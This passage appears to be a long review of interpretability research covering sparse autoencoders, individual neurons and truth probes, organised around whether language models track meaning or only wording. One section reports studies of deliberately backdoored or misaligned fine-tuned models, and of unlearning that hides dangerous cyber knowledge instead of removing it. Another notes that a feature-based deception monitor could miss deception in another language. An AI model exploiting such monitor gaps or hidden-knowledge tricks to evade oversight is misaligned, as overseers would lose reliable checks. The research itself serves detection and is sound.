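The experiment does show that similar predictions can come from very different intermediate states, so we can't work out what a layer contains from the predictions alone. In a separate test on sentence endings, the final-layer probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. These models are small and old, so their layer profiles may not carry over to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

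### Sentence patterns as a shortcut

Even if a model's activations contain meaning, its answers may depend on syntax. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 2 models on 21,606 sentences that state facts. Each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. Facts about countries, for example, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that only the grammar indicated the subject area.

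The researchers then tested the models on the same facts, using either the usual pattern or one from another subject area. The 13-billion-parameter model had the following accuracy:

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
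| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites barely affected accuracy, but moving a fact into another area's pattern cut accuracy by more than half. The smaller models lost similar amounts, so making the model larger didn't fix the problem.

Shaib and colleagues found that a syntactic pattern influences the model's answer only when the sentence still more or less makes sense. Accuracy with random words was only 0.13, so their most memorable example, a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", isn't typical.

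In this experiment, pattern and subject always went together, which is rarely true of ordinary text. Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models that they hadn't fine-tuned, using tasks from a public instruction dataset. On a sentiment classification task, with synonyms in the instructions, accuracy fell from 0.85 with familiar patterns to 0.48 with foreign ones for OLMo 2 7B, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the researchers had counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it, and as foreign if it didn't. A model that fails with one wording will probably fail again after a few words change to synonyms, so this sorting could explain much of the drop. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on this dataset.

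The fine-tuning results are more convincing, and they support the weak form of the claim. When syntax reliably predicts the answer in the training data, a model will rely on it, even if it has the knowledge to do better. But these results concern the models' outputs and don't show that meaning was missing from the activations.

### Does the bias lie in the model or in the sparse autoencoder?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often find shallow features in language models, such as one in Gemma 2 2B that responds to "The" at the start of a sentence. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) considers whether this is because language models don't represent much meaning or because SAEs are bad at finding it.

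In their experiments, an ordinary SAE can use about 20 of its 16,000 features for each token, and it is trained to minimise the error in reconstructing that token's activation. Spelling, grammar and formatting compete with meaning for those 20 places. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), standard SAEs also assume that the number of active features at one token is independent of the number at every other token. This assumption fits language poorly, because a topic can last for pages. An activation carries information from earlier tokens, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, but the SAE computes its features without using the ones it found at those tokens. Its training does not reward it for representing a topic the same way from one token to the next.

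Bhalla and colleagues changed the tool and left the model alone. They set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and added a term to the loss that rewards these for staying similar between neighbouring tokens. If $z_t$ holds the high-level features at token $t$, and $s$ measures the similarity of two sets of features, the main part of the new term is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\, z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\, z^{(j)}_{t-1})}}$$

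where $j$ runs over all the text samples in a training batch, including the current one. The term is small when a token's features resemble those of the token before it more than they resemble those from other texts.

The researchers trained probes on the resulting features to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The new SAE did significantly better than ordinary ones on subject and question, and about as well on part of speech. In Gemma 2 2B, it still captured 75% of the variation in the activations, compared with 75–76% for the ordinary SAEs.

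Since the model was the same throughout, its activations must have contained the extra information, so at least part of the bias comes from the tool. But the new term rewards any feature that stays constant within a text, whether or not it is about meaning. An open quotation mark or a block of code also lasts for many tokens. In a variant for Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. Probes then did 0.11 better at identifying which question a token came from but 0.02 worse at identifying its subject.

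### Averaging before looking for features

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, went further and gave the SAE the average activation of a whole passage, from 32 to 512 tokens long. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to turns in a conversation. Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B and examined 1,000 random features from each SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept or function, and no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain the response. By this test, 17.2% of features were high-level in an ordinary SAE, compared with 34.8% in one trained on averages.

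These figures depend on the SAE's input, so they don't measure the share of meaning in the model. Acevedo and colleagues found that averaging tokens weakens syntax and strengthens meaning, so an SAE trained on averages has less syntax to find. The other features aren't all syntactic, because a feature also fails the test if it has no clear interpretation.

A test of backtracking gives better evidence that the extra features track meaning. Backtracking is when a writer abandons one plan and tries another, and cue words such as "wait" are an unreliable sign of it. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without a cue word, while "Please wait by the entrance" has a cue word but no backtracking. After the researchers removed such cues from the texts, features from the averaged SAE still detected 66% of the backtracking, while features from the token-level SAEs detected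 less than 5%. With only the token-level SAEs, a researcher might have concluded that the model represents the word "wait" and not the change of plan.

### The same sentence in another language or script

But ordinary SAEs do capture some meaning. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used them to compare how Gemma 3 27B represents the same content in different forms. Serbian suits this comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one to the other. Switching alphabets can therefore change almost all of a sentence's tokens while keeping its words, grammar and meaning the same.

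Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases, and recorded which features were active at the last token. The measure of overlap was the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The final column below translates this into a rough count, supposing that each version activates 15 features:

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap | Shared features out of 15 |
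|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.73 | 13 |
| Wording | 0.63 | 12 |
| Language | 0.50 | 10 |
| Script, language and wording | 0.39 | 8 |
| All of these and meaning | 0.13 | 3 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share almost no surface information but about half of their active features. Unrelated sentences in the two languages share far fewer features. The overlap between the sentence and its paraphrase peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and declined towards the output. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) likewise found that changing the script of a Serbian sentence affects its features less than paraphrasing it does, and that larger models are less sensitive to script.

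This is evidence against the strong form of the claim, because a feature that tracked only tokens or their order couldn't respond to both the English and the Russian. But shared topics could account for much of the overlap, as they could in Acevedo and colleagues' experiments, because the unrelated sentences differ from the originals in topic as well as in what they assert.

The individual features were also less general than their labels implied. Researchers usually have a language model label each feature with a short description, based on the texts that activate it most. Karne selected features that responded to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as a topic. These features failed to respond to the Serbian version up to four times as often as to an English paraphrase. Selecting features with English and Russian may exaggerate this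 gap, but it can't explain why the features missed Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the same Serbian in Latin script. The labels don't show these failures, so someone using a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model might miss deception in Serbian that the feature would have detected in English.

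## What do individual neurons detect, and does later training change them?

Sparse-autoencoder features come from a second network and their labels usually come from a third, so either network could introduce a bias towards syntax. Neurons are part of the language model itself, but for several years most interpretability researchers avoided them because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to interpret than expected.

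### What triggers a neuron and what it adds

In models such as Llama and Qwen, each neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream $h$ and combines them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream. The vectors $g$, $u$ and $w$ stay fixed after training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so $g \cdot h$ acts as a gate on $u \cdot h$. If $g \cdot h = 3$ and $u \cdot h = -2$, the activation $a$ is −5.7. If $g \cdot h = -3$ instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only 0.3.

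A neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. It can add or subtract $w$, depending on the activation's sign, so researchers often treat the two signs, called poles, as separate units.

The vectors $g$ and $u$ determine when a neuron fires, while $w$ determines what it contributes. Nothing in the architecture forces these to concern the same thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name John. But in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. (Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it does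 this by subtracting $w$.)

This neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of input, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", which is surface information about the coming text. Still, to promote "John" in both places, the network needs information about which name fits each description, much as it needed some information about chemistry to break the line before "aluminum".

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the output vectors of many neurons as words. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

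The 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same moment, so a neuron that contributes one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative could still pass. The J-lens also describes contributions only in words, so it will probably describe "John" better than a contribution that has no natural word, such as one that redirects attention.

An output vector may not have a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different sizes. The paper also describes two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt went looking for such vectors, so ordinary neurons may rarely behave like this. Still, a label for the direction of $w$ might be right when the neuron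 fires weakly and wrong when it fires strongly.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons, out of about 460,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, that make the model write "The parents are" but "The parent is".

They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying two numbers. One is how much its activation changes when the subject goes from singular to plural, and the other is how strongly the model's preference for one verb form depends on that activation. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over the dataset, and checked whether the preference survived. If $m$ is the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, their measure for a set of neurons $C$ in a model $M$ is

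$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with all the neurons averaged. Suppose the full model favours "are" by 4 points, the averaged model has no preference, and the chosen neurons alone favour "are" by 3.8. Faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging only the chosen neurons, which should destroy the preference.

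About 200 neurons, with each neuron counted separately at each token position, were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly. The test sentences included harder ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject.

Earlier work had concluded that neurons were too entangled for this kind of analysis, partly because researchers had compared SAE features with the output of the whole MLP layer, which sums its neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they made the same comparison. A more accurate way of estimating each unit's importance closed the rest of the gap.

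The same approach found small sets of neurons that encode steps in factual reasoning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Steering the neurons that encoded steps like the one from city to state changed the model's answer. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so these neurons can't just be tracking which tokens are present.

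### Are neural networks already clean?

The return to neurons attracted wide attention in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons are tangled, but now argues that researchers misread the original evidence.

That evidence was mostly about polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must represent more than one. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers wrongly treat the two words as synonyms. The difference matters here because Cammarata mostly accepts that neurons respond to several things but disputes why.

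In the most famous example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now says that the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both. When Cammarata retrained the network with a more modern architecture, but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated concepts. Superposition predicts the opposite, because a smaller network should have to pack unrelated concepts together.

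The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In early audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. The other 2–4%, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles, remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

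These numbers come from different models, tools and standards, so the fiftyfold increase over three years doesn't measure how much clearer neurons became. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts the weak responses could say that it has three jobs or one broad one.

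The same neuron shows how an interpretability tool can make a neuron appear polysemantic. In some texts, the tool could not explain why it fired. The neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next, but the tool analyzed only the preceding text.

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining variety to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense given the one before, but a researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

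That history also fits the finding that transformers learn the patterns nearest the surface first. It doesn't quite establish that the neuron ended up tracking a meaning, because it could have learned a short list of strings. Testing the neuron on a passage about someone who built their own bookshelves, without using either phrase, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects on theoretical grounds that superposition, where features share directions, occurs only in the residual stream. Features that share directions interfere with each other, and the noise would be too great if this happened throughout a network. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If so, readable neurons wouldn't make the stream readable, and most attempts to find beliefs probe the stream.

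### How many neurons does one prediction need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, quantifies some of these claims. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the next-token loss rose by just 2.9%.

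They also traced which earlier parts of the network made each neuron fire and which later parts used its output, then grouped its activations into modes on that basis. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One exception responds mostly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The link could be the weather or just the spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

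A 2.9% rise in loss may be larger than it looks. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) makes a similar point about SAEs: inserting one of the best then available into a single layer usually degraded a model's predictions to those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. We can attempt the same conversion here using the Chinchilla scaling curve, a standard estimate of how loss falls with compute. On that curve, the part of the loss above about 1.69 shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.15. If the loss starts at 2.00, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.06, which corresponds to training with about a third of the compute. This is only a rough guide, because Qwen's starting loss and scaling curve may be different, but the weak activations together seem to contribute a fair amount to the model's predictions.

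A group that writes as inneratom-ai checked whether the result holds for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold:

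| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

So both sides can cite scale as evidence. Larger models are proportionally sparser, but there is more to examine behind each prediction.

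The 7.8% figure also excludes the one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%.

The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. If it sends only certain tokens to an expert, that expert's neurons will fire on a narrow range of tokens whatever they detect. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a general-purpose clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so that model's neurons may be selective for other reasons.

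Subject-verb agreement needs only 200 neurons, while the largest Gemma needs 286,000 to predict a single token, because the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues measured only the preference between two verb forms, and they left every other neuron at its average, which preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. The Gemma test measured the loss, which depends on the probability of the right token among the whole vocabulary, and it set the other neurons to zero. A particular behaviour can therefore have a small explanation even if a complete prediction doesn't. This is encouraging for anyone looking for a belief or a decision, provided they already know which behaviour to test.

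### What critics say a label leaves out

The essay's reception was mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose work on Othello-GPT found the linear probes for "mine" and "yours", thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

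Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right. Saying that a neuron has one main job describes what makes it fire strongly, but understanding the model's workings also requires knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. A researcher could correctly label every neuron involved and still be unable to predict what the model will say.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether their labels predict when neurons fire. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages made the neuron fire. This test was fairly easy, though, because it compared those passages with random text. Most random passages are obviously irrelevant to a description such as "shipwrecks", while a passage about a ferry timetable would be a harder test. More impressively, they used the descriptions to guess how strongly a neuron fires at each token,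 and replaced the real activations with the guesses. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it. They could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises this work but asks whether it helps anticipate what a model will do in new situations, which was part of interpretability's original purpose. The descriptions come from texts that researchers already have. This limitation matters especially for beliefs, because a belief has to guide behaviour across contexts, including ones missing from the dataset.

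### Which level does each neuron belong to?

Some of the easiest neurons to interpret concern only word statistics, not meaning. In 2024 Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each possible next token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If such a neuron adds 0.1 times the log frequency to every score, it doubles the odds of a word like "the" relative to a word a thousand times rarer. This is useful when the model's prediction is uncertain, because common words are then a safer guess.

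Other neurons stay active over long stretches of text. Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2023 that Pythia models have neurons that respond to a particular context, including one that is active throughout French text. Deleting such a neuron mainly harms predictions in that context.

Here is where the neurons described so far seem to fit:

| Neuron or group | What it tracks | Level |
|---|---|---|
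| Token-frequency | How common each possible next token is | Surface statistics |
| "iy" | "iy", then "diy" and "do it yourself" | Token identity, perhaps growing into meaning |
| Subject-verb agreement | Whether the subject is singular or plural | Syntax |
| John | Whether "John" should come next | A coming token, chosen using facts |
| French | The language of the text | Context |
| *Titanic* | The ship, related topics and sometimes a coming "boat" | Topic and coming token |
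| City to state | Which state contains a city | Fact |

The table isn't a random sample, so we can't use it to estimate what proportion of neurons is syntactic. We can't use Cammarata's 90% figure either, because a neuron for commas and a neuron for the *Titanic* both count as having a single function. But the table contains enough counterexamples to rule out the strong form of the claim for neurons as well as for directions. It also shows that the levels aren't cleanly separated, since the same neuron can respond to a topic and promote a token common in texts about it. We would expect this if next-token training rewards features that predict the immediate next token and also happen to help later.

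The French neuron may be the closest to a belief about a latent state. The language an author is writing in is a hidden state that affects every later word, although in practice the text makes it obvious. To count as a belief in Shai and colleagues' sense, the neuron's activation would have to vary with the strength of the evidence, rising a little for a French name in an English sentence and a lot for a whole French clause.

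### Is any of these neurons a belief or a decision?

None of the neurons in the table meets the definition of a model belief. The city-to-state neurons come closest, because they supply a fact the model needs and changing them changes the answer. But supplying "Texas" when Dallas comes up is different from accepting that Dallas is in Texas. If a character in a story insists that Dallas is in Ohio, a belief-like state should distinguish that claim from the true one, while neurons that only associate Dallas with Texas could fire the same way for both. The experiments on capitals don't test whether the city-to-state neurons make this distinction.

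A single neuron is also unlikely to hold a belief. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so its storage is spread out but still interpretable. If the model accepts that the Gospel's author was John, this probably depends on several pathways to the name, with the John neuron near the end of some of them.

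The best candidate for a neuron that tracks a decision would be one that changes a later answer when someone alters it, and there are thousands of those. The website *Neuron Persona Library* lists Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of the model's 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

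This shows that one neuron's output vector can override the identity that post-training gives a model, but not that the neuron normally determines what the model says about itself. The added vector was between half and 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream, so one neuron contributed about as much as the rest of the network combined. Nor does a model believe it is a virus when it says so, just as Claude 3 Sonnet didn't believe it was a bridge. The results also depend on one prompt. Under strong steering, changing only how the prompts were batched changed about a third of replies, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a rerun.

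A neuron is legible if a short description fits it, but whether a legible neuron is evidence of beliefs depends on what the correct description says. For example, a network that contained only neurons for punctuation would be perfectly legible, even though those neurons would not show that it had beliefs.

Readable neurons could still make the question easier to answer. When a researcher finds a direction that seems to separate true statements from false ones, they should be able to list the neurons that contribute most to it. If those neurons detect negation, quotation marks and formal writing, the direction is probably tracking wording. Neurons that detect the relevant facts would be better evidence of something like acceptance.

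### What fine-tuning does to neurons

This matters less if later training replaces what next-token training produced. The argument for surface-level states assumes that pre-training is the main influence on a model's internal states, but people mostly use models that have had a lot of post-training.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pre-training. They compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden problem. Some had backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off a different behaviour. Some showed emergent misalignment, and others had gone through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated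 to the trait.

This suggests that the new behaviour comes largely from changes in when existing neurons fire and how strongly. It supports part of the surface argument, because those neurons developed during next-token training. But they include neurons for facts and topics as well as grammar, so it doesn't follow that the fine-tuned model tracks mostly wording.

Unlearning is an especially clear case. Developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some worked through something resembling a backdoor. Someone who looked only at the models' answers would conclude that the knowledge was gone.

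These are all cases of narrow fine-tuning, which may not be typical. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves obvious traces of that subject in a model's activations, apparently because the model overfits. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removes most of these traces. Developers post-train chatbots on far more varied data, so the resulting changes may be less obvious and harder to attribute to particular neurons.

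### From base models to assistants and reasoning models

Researchers comparing ordinary chatbots with their base versions have also found much continuity. In 2025 Hongzhe Du and colleagues compared several open models before and after post-training and found that they stored facts in much the same places. The direction that separated true statements from false ones was very similar in both versions, and the base model's direction also worked for steering the post-trained model.

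By contrast, the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request changed between versions, and the base model's direction had limited effect on the post-trained model. This makes sense, because an assistant needs a general policy for declining requests, and a base model that continues documents has little use for one. Refusal is also the closest thing to a decision that Du and colleagues measured, so it would be risky to assume that results about decisions in base models carry over to assistants.

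Reasoning models, which post-training teaches to write out long chains of thought before they answer, seem to follow a similar pattern. Jake Ward and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that made a reasoning model derived from it backtrack, or change course. Adding the same direction to the base model didn't have this effect. The representation evidently existed before the reasoning training, but the network responded to it by backtracking only afterward.

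Also in 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues tried to get base models to reason without further training. They added vectors for individual reasoning steps at the points where a reasoning model would have used those steps. This closed up to 91% of the performance gap between base and reasoning models on maths problems, while steering only about 12% of the tokens. They concluded that base models can largely carry out the steps already, and that reasoning training teaches them when to do so.

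The best result is more favourable than the typical one, and it depended partly on the reasoning model's timing. Both experiments used open models that are small by current standards. Longer reinforcement learning on harder problems could well create new functions, not just rearrange old ones.

Fine-tuning shifted truth-probe scores in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, so post-training may change something that looks like belief even when it keeps the model's existing components.

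## Do truth probes read what a model believes or how a sentence is worded?

A change in a truth probe's score shows a change in the model's belief only if the probe measures belief. Researchers train these probes on true and false sentences, which usually differ in other ways too. For example, the words in "Paris is in France" occur together far more often than those in "Paris is in Japan", so a probe could learn to detect either truth or how often words occur together.

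### From labelled sentences to a direction

To build a truth probe, a researcher collects simple statements that they know to be true or false, runs each one through the model, and records the activation in one layer at the last token, which can draw on the whole statement. The simplest kind, the difference-of-means probe, needs only one subtraction:

$$\theta = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

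Here $\bar h_{\text{true}}$ is the average activation for the true statements and $\bar h_{\text{false}}$ the average for the false ones. The probe classifies a new statement as true if $\theta \cdot h$ is positive. This assumes the researcher has shifted the activations so that the midpoint of the two averages is zero. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which gradually adjusts $\theta$ until the probe gives the right labels high probability.

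Suppose an activation contained only two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the statement mentions things that often occur together, such as Paris and France, and −2 if it doesn't. For affirmative statements the two always agree, so the averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and $\theta$ is (2, 4). If the researcher also trains on negated statements, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and $\theta$ is (2, 0). The two probes give these scores:

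| Statement | Activation | Trained on affirmative statements | Trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe is right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one, even though the activation contains the truth in all four cases. Real activations have thousands of numbers without such neat meanings, but much of the dispute about truth probes is about whether they fail for the same reason, with the truth present in the activation but the probe reading something else.

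### The trouble with "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched, without using labels, for a truth probe that reads a model's activations and gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The following year Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network as a probe, using labelled statements about six topics, such as cities and animals. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used difference-of-means probes and tested whether editing activations along the resulting direction changed a model's answers about what is true.

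*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested the methods of Burns and of Azaria and Mitchell, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper on standards for belief reports that accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements to a set of common facts. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix this. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, so a stronger model might have represented negation better.

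Burns's method could also find a property other than truth, because truth isn't the only property that a statement and its negation can't share. "True in the world of Sherlock Holmes" is another, and so is "believed by most Westerners", at least roughly.

Training a probe on both affirmative and negated statements largely solves the problem of negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Their classifier separated the two, identifying simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detecting more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

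### Looking for one direction across forty datasets

New sentences can also differ from a probe's training data in ways other than negation. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better, at 63%.

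The researchers then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested them on three kinds they had held back. Accuracy for Llama 2 7B rose to about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model. For Mistral 7B, a difference-of-means probe reached 77%. The variety of datasets mattered much more than their size, since ten examples from each worked about as well as 800.

This supports a shared representation of truth, but a modest one. A probe that is wrong 30% of the time could be reading several partial clues. Some may be stylistic, because GPT-4 wrote the false answers for many datasets, while people wrote the true ones. The probe also combined activations from selected attention heads in different layers, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't have shown that the model represents truth in one place.

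### Typos, translations and Yoda

A probe that fails on new wording may have learned the wrong direction, or the model may represent truth differently in unusual text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to test the second possibility separately by changing the wording of statements and retraining the probes on the changed versions. They reasoned that if even a retrained probe fails, the problem is in the model's representation.

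They used four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, TruthfulQA, and two sets of exam-style questions called OpenBookQA and MMLU. They rewrote the statements in five ways:

- typing errors, from one to five per statement
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true
- the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
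- machine translation into French and Spanish

They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity, which is 10 if a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 0.1. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they confirmed that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that are rarer in that data.

The researchers tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with three methods. Two were probes of the activations, one linear and one a small neural network. For the third, they asked the model whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers.

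Their measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. Here is how steeply the AUC changed as perplexity rose, where a larger negative number means a faster decline:

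| Model | Neural-network probe | Linear probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |

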